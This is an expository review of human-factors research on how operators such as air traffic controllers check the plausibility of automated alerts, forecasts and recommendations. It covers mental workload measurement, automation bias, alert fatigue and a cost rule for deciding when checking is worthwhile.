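# Checking the plausibility of automated outputs: mental workload, distrust and disregard among operators

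## What is a plausibility check, and what does it ask of an operator?

In a plausibility check, an operator judges whether a machine's output is believable by comparing it with other information or with what they expect. Air traffic controllers, nurses, emergency dispatchers and rail signallers all have to do this because the alarms, forecasts and recommendations they receive are sometimes wrong. They have to do it alongside their other work, such as keeping traffic moving or looking after patients.

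An air traffic controller sees two aircraft on the radar screen. One is flying level, and the other is climbing towards it from below, with instructions to stop 1,000 feet beneath it. A red tag starts to blink beside the aircraft. It comes from the short-term conflict alert, a program that warns when two aircraft are about to come too close, typically within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Some versions of this program extend each flight path in a straight line and ignore planned level-offs (Humm and Abate, 2022, *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*). If that is the cause here, the alert is false and the controller can leave both aircraft alone, but if the pilot misheard the instruction, the alert is right.

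Controllers have little time to check whether a conflict alert is right. Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud (2010), in *PASS Final report*, analysed 180 European incidents in which a conflict alert or an aircraft's own collision-avoidance system went off. On average, the conflict alert came 26 seconds before the aircraft lost their required separation in en-route airspace, and 20 seconds before in the airspace around airports. Controllers gave their first instruction about 10 seconds after the alert, and pilots took roughly another 10 to respond. Subtracting these averages gives a crude estimate of the time left, about six seconds en route and none around airports. Losing separation is still well short of a collision, and the sample leans towards serious incidents, so an ordinary alert may leave more time.

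### The steps of a check

EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, states that when an alert appears, the controller shall "without delay assess the situation and if necessary take action". The controller notices the output, recalls or looks for independent evidence, compares it with the output, decides, and then returns to the interrupted task.

A check can fail as early as the noticing stage. A busy controller may miss a small blinking tag altogether, and EUROCONTROL adds that the same lapse that made a controller overlook a conflict may also make them miss the reason for the alert.

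The most readily available evidence is usually the operator's own memory. Our controller remembers telling the pilot where to level off, but that is weak evidence that the pilot heard the instruction correctly. The altitude the pilot has selected in the cockpit is better evidence, and aircraft can transmit it. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, tested a conflict alert that uses this selected altitude and can detect both a wrong clearance and a misheard one. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that memory also takes time to build. Operators of industrial plants carried in their heads the results of earlier predictions and decisions, not raw readings, and some came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

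The difficulty of the comparison depends on the error. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, reviewed 315 conflict alerts from West African upper airspace. In 229 of them, only one aircraft was present, and the system had mistaken two position readings of it for two aircraft in conflict. A controller who spots the doubled label can check such an alert with little more than a glance. The level-off case is harder because both aircraft exist and are converging. The controller has also already decided that the conflict is solved, and people tend to look for information that supports a decision they have already made.

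The operator then decides whether to act, dismiss the alert or wait for more evidence. The radar in the West African system updates an aircraft's position only every 5 to 12 seconds, so waiting for one more reading can use up most of the time in which a controller would normally have spoken to the pilot.

Afterwards the controller has to return to the earlier task, and needs time to gather their thoughts before going on. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025) call this delay a resumption lag in *Signal Design Handbook*, a guide written for the US Federal Aviation Administration. A false alert causes this lag even when the controller immediately sees that it is false.

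Most of the work of checking an output's plausibility leaves no trace. In the European incidents, controllers did not react to about 14% of conflict alerts. Some of those controllers may have checked the alert and rightly rejected it, and others may never have seen it, but the percentage doesn't separate the two cases.

### Alarms, forecasts and recommendations

When an alarm concerns a condition that already exists, the operator can check that condition if there is time. A nurse who hears that a patient's oxygen level is low, for example, can look at the patient and at the sensor on the finger. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin report that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton proposed in 1995 that "alarm" should mean an ongoing danger that needs immediate action, and "alert" an event that may happen soon. Air traffic control has not adopted this distinction, and in ordinary use "alert" covers both.

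An operator can check a forecast only by examining the grounds for it, because the predicted event has not happened yet. This works fairly well for some forecasts. The conflict alert, for example, in effect predicts that two aircraft will come too close if both carry on as they are. A controller who knows that one of them is about to level off can reject that condition, and therefore the prediction.

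An operator can't check a probability forecast against a single outcome. Humm and Abate studied a proposed tool for predicting go-arounds, in which a landing aircraft breaks off its approach and climbs away. The tool compares the approach with records of earlier ones and estimates how likely a go-around is. If it gives 80% and the aircraft lands, the forecast isn't necessarily wrong, because an 80% chance means that about one in five such approaches should end in a landing. A long record of cases could reveal a bad tool, but the controller on duty has only one case. The nine controllers in the study found the percentage hard to understand and wanted to know where it came from. They could name some indirect evidence for a forecast, such as silence on the radio, since a crew busy with a go-around might not answer when cleared to land. But the controllers were imagining a tool that was not yet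 running, and a crew can be silent for other reasons.

Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to tell whether the forecast was right. Once the controller has turned one of two converging aircraft, nobody can see whether they would have lost separation. Go-around forecasts avoid this problem, because after holding a departing aircraft on the ground, the controller can still see whether the arriving one lands or climbs away. Earlier warning does not necessarily make a forecast easier to check. Controllers have planning tools that look 20 to 30 minutes ahead, compared with at most two minutes for the short-term alert, which gives them more time to check but also leaves more time for the flights to change.

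A recommendation proposes an action, such as turning an aircraft 10 degrees to the right. It also contains a forecast that there will be a conflict unless somebody acts. That forecast is as hard to check as any other, but the operator can test part of the proposed action at once by looking at what else is flying to the right. Several actions may be acceptable, so the operator has to judge whether the recommendation is good enough rather than whether it is true.

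### Measuring mental workload

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and thinking capacity that their current tasks take up. Nobody can measure this share directly. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) defines workload slightly differently, as the perceived cost of accomplishing a task, and groups the usual measures into questionnaires, performance measures and physiological signals.

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland developed in 1988. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they choose the one that contributed more to their load. The overall score is the average of the six ratings, each weighted by the number of times its scale was chosen. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task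 Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) repeats a common criticism, that the single total can hide the separate factors. For example, a controller short of time and a controller irritated by a noisy alarm may get the same score.

Workload ratings can also fall when people are given an extra task. In *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025), a virtual-reality experiment, ratings rose clearly, as expected, when participants had to do arithmetic on top of their main task. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), participants dealt with a crash or an unexpected pedestrian in driving scenarios, and those who also did a memory exercise gave lower ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration. Perhaps the exercise relieved boredom, but the ratings alone can't confirm that. A questionnaire given at the end of a session also covers the whole session, so it can easily miss the effect of a ten-second check.

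A second task gives a more continuous measure of workload. For example, the researcher asks the operator to respond to a tone while doing the main job, and slower responses suggest less spare capacity. But the second task itself adds to the workload. It may also miss a rise in workload if the operator keeps answering the tones promptly but does the main job less well.

Tracking the eyes or recording other bodily signals avoids the extra task. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and researchers also record eye movements, heart activity and brain signals. They have not agreed on which signal is the most reliable, and the signals do not always match. In *Physiological Measures of the Mental Workload* (2025), a study of people wearing a powered suit on their legs, a stress index gave no significant result, but pupil size tracked the NASA-TLX answers, more closely for the right eye than for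 the left. Pupils also respond to light, which changes all day in a control tower. Eye movements show where a person looked, but not what they took in. Bainbridge noted that operators who have to keep a log "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

All these methods measure total load. To learn how much load checking adds, a researcher has to compare people who check with people who do the same job without checking.

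### Errors, responses and the four uses of automation

A tool can err by signaling an event that is not happening or will not happen, which is a false alarm, or by failing to signal a real event, which is a miss. Aviation documents often separate false alerts from nuisance alerts, which follow the program's rules correctly but are of no use to the controller. The level-off alert is a nuisance alert in that vocabulary, but a false alarm in the plain sense because no conflict was coming. Published false alarm rates can differ a good deal just because some include nuisance alerts and others don't.

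Compliance means taking the action a tool's alert calls for, and reliance means assuming that all is well when the tool gives no alert. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin take these terms from work by Meyer in 2001. Both describe an operator's behaviour, and neither implies that the operator checked anything. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. A person can show this bias and still be right if the machine is right. Alert fatigue is the decline in response among people who receive many false or unimportant alerts.

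Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), gave the field its standard terms for the wider pattern. *Use* is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is ignoring or switching off a tool that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as its common cause. These often occur because whoever set the alarm's threshold did not consider the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases the tool looks at. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance, and it can promote both misuse and disuse.

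These words imply a judgement that is sometimes premature. Diack and colleagues classed 313 of their 315 alerts as false. When they surveyed 26 controllers, 19 said that they analyse such an alert before acknowledging it and 7 that they just inhibit it. It is unclear whether inhibiting it counts as disuse. A controller who inhibited every alert would have lost the two valid ones, but the other controllers were analysing alerts that were false more than 99% of the time, and 19 of the 26 said that false alerts raised their workload. These are questionnaire answers, not observations of what the controllers did. Organisations face the same choice. IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, reports that nuisance alerts have led some air navigation providers to deactivate their safety systems completely.

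### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about industrial process control, doubted that the operator could check the machine properly, although the vocabulary so far implies it. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails. But the company installed the automatic system because it was supposed to do the job better than the operator. If a computer decides faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

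She also argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and that they learn how a process behaves only through practice and feedback. An operator who has spent years watching a system run smoothly gets little of either. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

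The impossibility claim is too strong for many plausibility checks. It holds where the operator would have to redo the machine's calculation with the same data. But the controller in the opening scene knows about an instruction that the program left out, and that one fact is enough to reject the result, even though nobody could repeat the calculation by hand. A check therefore has very little chance of working unless the operator has evidence that the machine lacks.

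The point about skill still holds despite this objection, because independent evidence helps only someone who can find and interpret it. How much it matters depends on how much of the job is automated. Controllers still scan their traffic and often resolve a conflict before any alert appears, so unlike a plant operator who only watches, they practise daily the skill that a check requires. However, Bainbridge argued from general findings about memory and manual control and did not measure how quickly the ability to judge an output fades.

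Continued practice also has drawbacks. Bainbridge cites thin but relevant evidence, a 1980 conference talk by Ephrath about a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid than without one. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

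## How much mental effort does checking take?

An imperfect aid takes over some of an operator's work, such as searching the radar screen for conflicts, but adds the work of judging its output. Workload ratings cover both, so a lower rating with the aid can mean that checking took little effort, that the aid removed more work than checking added, or that people were hardly checking.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that detects conflicts between aircraft. The experiments simulated Free Flight, a proposed scheme in which pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed and are mainly responsible for staying apart. Controllers intervene only if separation falls below a set value. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the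 second the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

The lower workload and the poorer detection may have the same cause. A controller who leaves the search to the aid saves effort, but also loses the independent picture of the traffic that would reveal a conflict the aid has missed. Examining the potential conflicts the aid flags may also take time away from the controller's own search. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) suggest this in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, which examines cases from 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft over Sweden lost separation although the conflict detection tool was working as designed.

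### Working with slightly wrong predictions

Some outputs are more or less accurate rather than simply right or wrong. A predicted arrival time can be off by 10 seconds or two minutes, and Hunt (2013), in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*, points out that a mostly accurate prediction can still help a controller decide. Checking such a prediction means estimating how far off it is and in which direction.

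Hunt's data came from a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center in January 2013. *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Air Traffic Controller Performance*, by Mercer, Bienert and colleagues, describes the simulation in full. Four retired controllers, averaging nearly 24 years of experience, handled traffic descending towards Atlanta. They had to get each arriving aircraft to a fixed point within 20 seconds of its scheduled time. Their screens showed each aircraft's predicted delay and any predicted conflicts, and they could try out a new route before issuing it.

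The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the predictions. Wind forecasts were off by 0, 10, 20 or 30 knots, and in some runs the aircraft also climbed and descended differently from what the computer assumed. In the 12 main runs, 578 of 598 aircraft (97%) still arrived within 25 seconds of schedule. Every three minutes the controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6. Average ratings ranged only from 2.2 to 2.37 across the error levels, with no significant difference. The traffic pattern mattered more, with averages of 2.5 for one pattern and 2.1 for the other.

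By these ratings, correcting for bad predictions took almost no extra effort. However, the errors stayed the same throughout each 55-minute run, so the controllers could work out the pattern once and then keep correcting for it. Mercer and colleagues expect that errors that changed more often would disrupt this learning. In real operations the weather changes, and Hunt argues that controllers have to readjust their expectations of such a tool at the start of every shift. The order of the runs may also have hidden some effort, because the researchers increased the errors step by step while the controllers, who had never worked this airspace before, were getting more practice.

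The effort of checking may have shown up instead in aircraft losing separation. This happened five times, counting some later exploratory runs, always when both the wind errors and the aircraft errors were large. Mercer and colleagues suggest that controllers were so busy filtering and translating faulty information that they missed or misjudged a neighbouring aircraft. That is reasonable, but five events are weak support. All five happened in the two harder traffic patterns. Two involved the same controller and the same pair of aircraft under different call signs, and another two came in a run without the new tools. Two runs with an even larger wind error, 40 knots, produced none.

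Effort differed more clearly with how people used the tools. The simulation ran as two parallel copies with two controllers in each. In one copy, the controller of the higher airspace designed a route with the planning tool and read it out to the pilot. In the other, the controller designed a route the same way but then gave the pilot a series of headings that roughly followed it. This second method limited the controller's exposure to the tool's errors, but the controller had to work out the solution twice. The average workload was 1.9 in the first copy and 2.7 in the second, a gap more than four times as large as the one between the lowest and highest error levels. The second copy was also slightly less punctual, with 94% of aircraft on time against 99%. With only two people in each group, though, the workload gap could reflect how high each person tended to rate. The second method does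 not necessarily indicate distrust either, because Hunt found that the controllers' trust in the tools was distinct from how they used them.

### Checking against the clock

Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, tested 16 volunteers at a US Federal Aviation Administration research centre. Unlike the Atlanta controllers, who had decades of experience, the volunteers had no experience of traffic flow management, the job of steering flights around storms and congestion. They had four minutes to reroute five flights. Each flight had six open routes, and each route had a score based on weather, congestion and delay. A tool recommended either one route or three and displayed their details immediately. The volunteers had to click on any other route and wait three seconds to see its details.

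With one recommendation per flight, a full check means looking up the other five routes for all five flights. Under these settings, the operator would wait roughly 75 seconds, almost a third of the time available, before starting to compare routes. With three recommendations, the wait would be roughly 45 seconds.

In the reliable scenarios, a single recommendation was the best route for four of the five flights, and in the unreliable scenarios it was always the second or third best. The researchers also varied how busy people were with two side jobs, answering messages and reporting crowded airspace, giving them either four or ten of each. On ten-point scales from the NASA-TLX questionnaire, the busier condition raised ratings of mental demand from 5.1 to 6.5, time pressure from 4.6 to 6.5 and effort from 5.0 to 6.3.

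The tool's reliability, by contrast, had no significant effect on any of these ratings, but it did affect the quality of decisions. Poor recommendations did little harm when participants had few side jobs, but rerouting scores were lowest when participants were busy and the recommendations were poor. Woroch and colleagues explain that busy participants did not have time to evaluate the alternatives and had to rely on the tool. If that is right, a workload questionnaire can miss the harm done by bad advice, because people who are already working as hard as they can will check less rather than work harder. The sample of 16 may also have been too small to reveal a modest rise in the ratings.

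Extra side work increased mental demand, time pressure and effort more when the tool made one recommendation than when it made three. This is surprising, since three options give people more to compare. A likely reason is that people could see more of the evidence without waiting when the tool made three recommendations, though the experiment did not test this.

Knowing the tool also made checking take less effort. Half the volunteers had learned in which situations its recommendations were reliable. They did no better than the others when side work was light, but clearly better when it was heavy. They could skip much of the evaluation when they knew the tool was reliable, whereas the others had to evaluate everything or guess.

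### What the extra effort buys

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two online experiments, with 90 people each, that varied how much evidence participants had to examine. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe on a proposed trajectory. Everyone saw six charts describing the trajectory. Some saw only these charts, some first saw three screens about satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry, and some also had to answer a question about each screen. Participants made a provisional decision, saw a scripted recommendation from an "AI Mission Computer", and then made a final decision. They did this ten times, with no time limit.

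In the first experiment the recommendation was always right. Before people saw it, their decisions matched it 60% to 85% of the time without the background screens and 80% to 95% of the time with them. The screens therefore improved people's own judgement, but those who used them reported more effort. Once the recommendation appeared, average agreement was around 90% in every group, so people made about the same decisions whether or not they had studied the background.

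In the second experiment, the recommendation was right only 60% of the time and failed under particular weather conditions, which participants had to discover for themselves. People with the background screens again reported more mental demand and effort, but this time the screens helped. The more background people had, the less often they accepted a wrong recommendation, though even with the most background they still accepted about 40% of them.

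The same reading added almost nothing to the final decision when the adviser was perfect, but it was valuable when the adviser was poor. Operators therefore need some idea of how often a tool is wrong to decide whether a check is worth the effort. Most operators would not keep a tool that is wrong 40% of the time, so the benefit in an ordinary control room is probably smaller than in the second experiment.

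Half the participants had to mark each of the six trajectory charts as good, bad or maybe. They tended to report more mental demand and frustration than those who only looked at the charts, but their decisions were not significantly better. Making people process information actively is evidently not enough to improve their decisions if the information does not help them recognise the tool's errors. Explanations also take effort to read, whether or not they help.

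Srivastava and colleagues conclude that background information reduces overreliance "without much added workload". Their study was a lenient test of that claim because participants had unlimited time and no other duties, and rated their workload once, at the end. A controller who has 20 or 30 seconds before two aircraft lose separation would find three extra screens far more demanding.

### Why watching a mostly correct tool is tiring

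An operator also spends effort between errors by staying ready for one, a state psychologists call vigilance. In 1948 Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators who missed signals. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

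Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that vigilance is hard mental work. The natural explanation for falling detection rates had long been boredom, with too little happening to keep people alert. But people who have just finished a long watch rate it as demanding on the NASA-TLX. Blood flow in the brain also slows during the watch as the detection rate falls, but it does not slow in people who look at the same display without having to find anything. The watcher has to compare each event with a remembered standard, decide, and do the same again moments later, with few chances to rest.

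If a tool is wrong in 3 outputs out of 100, an operator who wants to catch all three errors has to check the plausibility of all 100 outputs, because nothing marks the wrong ones. Improving the tool reduces the number of errors to find but not the number of outputs to check. It also makes checking less rewarding, since the tool nearly always turns out to be right.

The findings from laboratory watches apply most directly to someone whose whole job is to supervise an automatic system. Controllers and nurses, however, talk to people, move between tasks and see the results of their decisions, all of which break up the watch. Boredom may still contribute, since people can find the same watch both dull and exhausting. Woroch and colleagues note that operators who trust a tool sometimes choose not to use it in quiet periods, either to avoid boredom or to stay alert.

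### Do aids still lower the total?

Operators may still be better off with an imperfect aid than without one, and the NASA simulation supports this view. In its final runs, the researchers removed the new planning tools to imitate the equipment of the time. Without the tools, the controllers' average workload was 3.3, compared with 2.6 to 2.7 with them, and 87% of aircraft arrived on time, compared with at least 94%. The predictions were faulty in all of these runs, so even error-prone tools saved effort. However, each set of tools had only two runs, and the order was not balanced.

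*Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* also reports that, in an experiment with 24 participants, an imperfect aid that detected conflicts and recommended solutions improved performance and reduced workload. Woroch and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Trapsilawati and colleagues in which even the "unreliable" version of such an aid resolved conflicts without creating new ones 80% of the time, and people did better with it than with no aid.

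Aids do not always save effort. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* describes a simplified air traffic experiment in which a system offered solutions when a controller's own decisions were making the traffic too complicated. Efficiency and safety improved compared with fully manual work. But more of this support made participants more frustrated and less accepting of the system, and their workload ratings did not improve.

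Part of the difference may lie in the kind of work that an aid takes over. In the NASA simulation, one small feature reduced workload about as much as the full set of tools. When a controller typed in a new speed for an aircraft, the display immediately recalculated the aircraft's delay, which the controller would otherwise have worked out mentally or waited to see confirmed on the radar. A recommended solution, by contrast, often arrives when the controller is already forming a plan, so the controller has two plans to compare. This can't be the whole explanation, because the imperfect aid in the 24-person experiment also recommended solutions, yet reduced workload.

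The objection therefore holds for some aids, but it is about average workload. A controller can have an easier hour overall and still face a burst of extra work when an output looks wrong, possibly at the busiest moment.

### Time spent checking AI-written code

Some of the most recent evidence comes from software development, where people work more slowly and can usually postpone a check. In 2025 Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, followed 16 experienced programmers through 246 tasks and analysed recordings of their screens. When allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the output. Current models make fewer mistakes but write much more code to review, so the share could have risen or fallen since then.

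Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company about a year after it introduced AI tools. The company works in heavily regulated fields such as public health and taxation. Seven of the ten software engineers and one of the three architects described a heavier cognitive load, but none of the three testers or five senior managers did. One engineer said he had to go through the results line by line because he was accountable for them. Another said the work would be much faster if engineers weren't responsible for the code the AI produced.

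Some of this load came from sources other than checking. The engineer who read line by line also felt he ought to do more now that the AI let him do more. A colleague said the tool eased his load but made him more anxious about getting something wrong. Alami and colleagues also cite a field study by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues in which developers felt AI had improved their workload, especially on repetitive and structured tasks. The Danish interviews are volunteers' accounts of their work at one company and include no timings.

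Unlike a controller facing a conflict alert, engineers can also reduce the mental load by running the code, leaving a doubtful part until the next day or asking a colleague to review it.

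## When do operators check, and when do they just follow or ignore?

An operator who receives an alert can follow it, ignore it or check it first. Checking is not always the best choice, because it takes time and attention, and the operator may already be fairly sure of the answer. Comparing the expected loss from each choice gives a simple rule for when to check.

### A cost rule for one alert

Let p be the chance that the alert is right. If the operator knows nothing else about the case, p is the tool's precision, the share of its alerts that are right. Let M be the loss from ignoring a true alert, F the loss from acting on a false one, and c the loss from making a check that always shows whether the alert is right.

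If an alert is true with probability p, ignoring it leads to an average loss of pM, where M is the loss from ignoring a true alert. Following it leads to an average loss of (1 − p)F, where F is the loss from following a false one. Checking always adds a loss of c, but the operator then always does the right thing. Checking is therefore the best choice only if c is below both pM and (1 − p)F, which means that p has to lie between c/M and 1 − c/F.

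Suppose M is 100 and F is 10. In a quiet period, the burden of a check might be 2, which makes checking worthwhile for any alert with p between 0.02 and 0.8. In a busy period, when other jobs are waiting, the burden of the same check might rise to 8, and checking is worthwhile only for p between 0.08 and 0.2. If the burden is above about 9.1, checking is never worthwhile, because the operator does better by ignoring alerts with p below 0.09 and following the rest.

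Two alerts, one probably false and the other as likely true as false, have these average costs:

| Chance that the alert is right | Ignore | Follow | Check when quiet | Check when busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

In the quiet period, the operator will probably check both tools. In the busy period, the operator will probably ignore the first and follow the second, without checking either. Time pressure can therefore produce both blind disregard and blind acceptance, even in one person within the same hour. A supervisor might mistake this effect of a heavier workload for distrust of one tool and overtrust of the other.

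These figures are invented, and no operator works them out during a shift, but the rule itself has been published. Schuler (2024) sets it out in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan doctoral dissertation, and credits it to Yang, who supervised the work. Yang's version includes rewards as well as penalties, so M is the reward for catching a real event plus the penalty for missing it, and F is the equivalent sum for false alarms.

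### Checks that err and alerts that arrive together

The rule assumes a perfect check. Suppose the check is right nine times out of ten, and the operator applies it to an alert with p = 0.5. If the check suggests a false alarm, the chance that the alert is true drops to 10%. The average loss would then be 10 from ignoring the alert and 9 from following it, so the operator should still follow it. Neither result would change the decision, so the check is worth nothing. For an alert with p = 0.2, the same check is useful, but it is worth at most 5.2, compared with 8 for a perfect one.

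*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) reaches a similar result for a control room where a sensor signals that a milk container is empty and needs cleaning. With the costs and probabilities in that example, the operator should start cleaning at every alert, even when they think the container still has milk in it. The operator then contributes nothing of their own to the decision.

Checking can also do harm by delaying the response to a true alert, as when a conflict alert leaves a controller only seconds to act. If the delay adds a loss D whenever the alert is true, the average loss from checking is c + pD. The delay is therefore a stronger reason not to check when the alert is more likely to be true.

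When several alerts arrive at once, checking one makes the others wait, which raises c. But if one faulty sensor set off the whole group, a single check may settle them all. The rule also leaves out what operators learn by checking. If they never find out whether the alerts they ignored were true, they can learn a tool's precision only by checking some alerts.

### Alarms that nobody can verify

For some alarms, such as a remote smoke detector or an icing alert in flight, the operator has no other data to check. Under the rule, the operator should then follow every alarm if p is above F/(M + F) and otherwise ignore every one.

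In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested how people responded to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a habit called probability matching. Only about 10% responded to all or none. Matching is wasteful if ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, but someone who responds to a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time.

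Response rates alone can be misleading. When 75% of alarms are true, a person who checks every alarm perfectly and acts only on the true ones also responds to 75% of them, and is never wrong. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found in the first of four experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that group averages can mislead too.

In that experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies while containers passed a quality control station, about six a minute. An alarm marked some containers as faulty, and the students had five seconds to send each one for rework or let it pass. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so M and F were both 4 and the best policy changed at p = 0.5. Depending on the group, the alarms were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. The students first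 practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then the researchers told them the alarm's actual record.

The average response rate rose with precision and, in the groups at 50% and below, looked like probability matching. Individual students behaved quite differently from these averages. At 70% and 90% precision, 16 of 21 followed almost every alarm. At 50% and below, 16 of 35 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 responded to only some, and 3 followed nearly all. In total, 35 of the 56 students used an all-or-none strategy, far more than the 10% that Bliss and colleagues reported. It is unclear why the two experiments differ so much.

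The students who ignored an alarm that was usually false acted sensibly under the experiment's scoring, and ignoring it left them more time for the ordering task. In a real plant, missing a fault may do far more harm than responding needlessly, so ignoring even a mostly false alarm could be a serious mistake. For such cases, Manzey and colleagues recommend binding instructions to respond to every alarm, like those airline pilots have for their collision-avoidance system.

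### Alarms that operators can verify

In the second experiment, 80 other students could also check a container by opening an image of its heat distribution, which always revealed the truth. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies.

In the first experiment, students in the three lower-precision groups completed about 75 orders in 13 minutes, at 1.5 points each, so by a rough estimate those eight seconds were worth a little over one point. By the cost rule, checking should be worthwhile when p is between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. The students should therefore have ignored the alarms that were right 10% of the time and followed those that were right 90% of the time.

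At 90% precision, students mostly followed the alarms, although many still checked a good share of them. At 10%, they checked almost every alarm, and no student ignored 90% or more. They gave up more than a point to avoid an average loss of 0.4. As a result, they made more correct decisions at 10% precision (98%) than at 70% (82%). Checking took time from the other task, though. Students in the three groups at 50% precision and below completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 when they had no way to check.

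The students accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of letting a bad one through, although the penalties were the same. Checking at 10% precision would have been worthwhile only if M had been about three times its actual value. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story may have made missed faults seem worse, or that people generally mind an error less when it comes from obeying an alarm than from ignoring one.

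The third and fourth experiments, with 60 students each, made checking more burdensome in different ways. The third lengthened a check to about 14 seconds. By the same rough estimate, each check then lost students about two points, so checking would hardly be worthwhile at any precision. Students checked slightly less, but checking was still the most common response at every precision up to 70%.

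The fourth experiment added a third task, replacing the coolant in a series of tanks. The students now mostly followed alarms without checking at 70% precision as well as at 90%. At 10% they ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 students in that group ignored more than nine in ten. Checking remained the main response only at 30% and 50%, so the range in which people checked had shrunk from both ends, as the cost rule predicts for a busy period. But each student worked with only one level of precision, so the experiment did not test whether the same person would follow one tool and ignore another.

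Heavier work also made students less likely to check when the system stayed silent. When 7% of the silences were missed faults, students checked about 40% of all silences with the lighter workload, but only about 9% with the third task. When 2% were missed faults, they checked almost none with the lighter workload.

The cost rule doesn't explain why a third task changed behaviour so much more than a longer check, since both raise c. Perhaps people notice how busy they are more readily than how much time a check takes from other work. However, the comparison is between separate groups of students, all of whom could respond to an alarm with a couple of mouse clicks. Operators whose responses take a lot of work may be less willing to follow an alarm without checking.

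### Checking that never paid

Schuler ran an experiment in which checking an automated aid was not worthwhile at any level of precision. The 125 students acted as drone operators and completed 100 ten-second trials. In each trial, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, for up to 10 points, and reported whether four camera images contained a threat, for up to 5 points. The aid announced whether there was a threat. To check it, students had to switch from the tracking display to the images.

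A wrong report earned no points but lost none, so M and F were each at most 5, and a check could gain at most 2.5 points. Schuler found that tracking scores were on average 3.97 points lower in trials with a check. Checking may not have caused all of this difference, since people who were poor at tracking may also have checked more. But even at p = 0.5, the true loss from checking would have to be more than a third smaller for a check to gain more points than it lost.

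Five groups of students received alarms that were right 18%, 33%, 46%, 57% and 67% of the time, respectively. The first three groups should therefore have ignored the alarms, and the other two should have followed them. The groups checked between 63% and 85% of alarms in the first 25 trials, and still checked between 40% and 65% in the last 25.

Most groups moved towards the best policy. At 18% precision, students ignored 8% of alarms without checking at the start and 36% at the end. The group at 67% followed 34% of alarms without checking at the start and 54% at the end. The group at 46%, where an alarm was about as likely to be false as true, checked the most throughout. Individual students differed widely from these averages. By the end, 8 of the 25 students at 57% precision were following nearly every alarm without checking, and another 8 were checking nearly every one.

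Schuler didn't tell the students how precise the aid was, so some early checking may have been an attempt to find out. But they received feedback after every trial whether they checked or not, so this is a weak explanation for the checking that remained after 75 trials. Total scores also rose, mainly because the students got better at tracking, which could partly be due to practice with the joystick.

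The dissertation also combines results from 22 studies in which people did an aided task and another task at the same time. As alarms became more precise, people checked them less often and more often followed them without checking. The two trend lines cross at about 70% precision. An earlier review found that aids become worth having at about the same level, and Schuler concludes that people check appropriately.

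The cost rule gives a reason to doubt this, because the precision at which people should stop checking depends on F and c. A threshold of 70% can therefore be too high for one job and too low for another. The evidence on checking is also thin, because only three publications supplied data on how often people checked alarms. A straight line also can't show a point at low precision where people stop checking alarms and start ignoring them.

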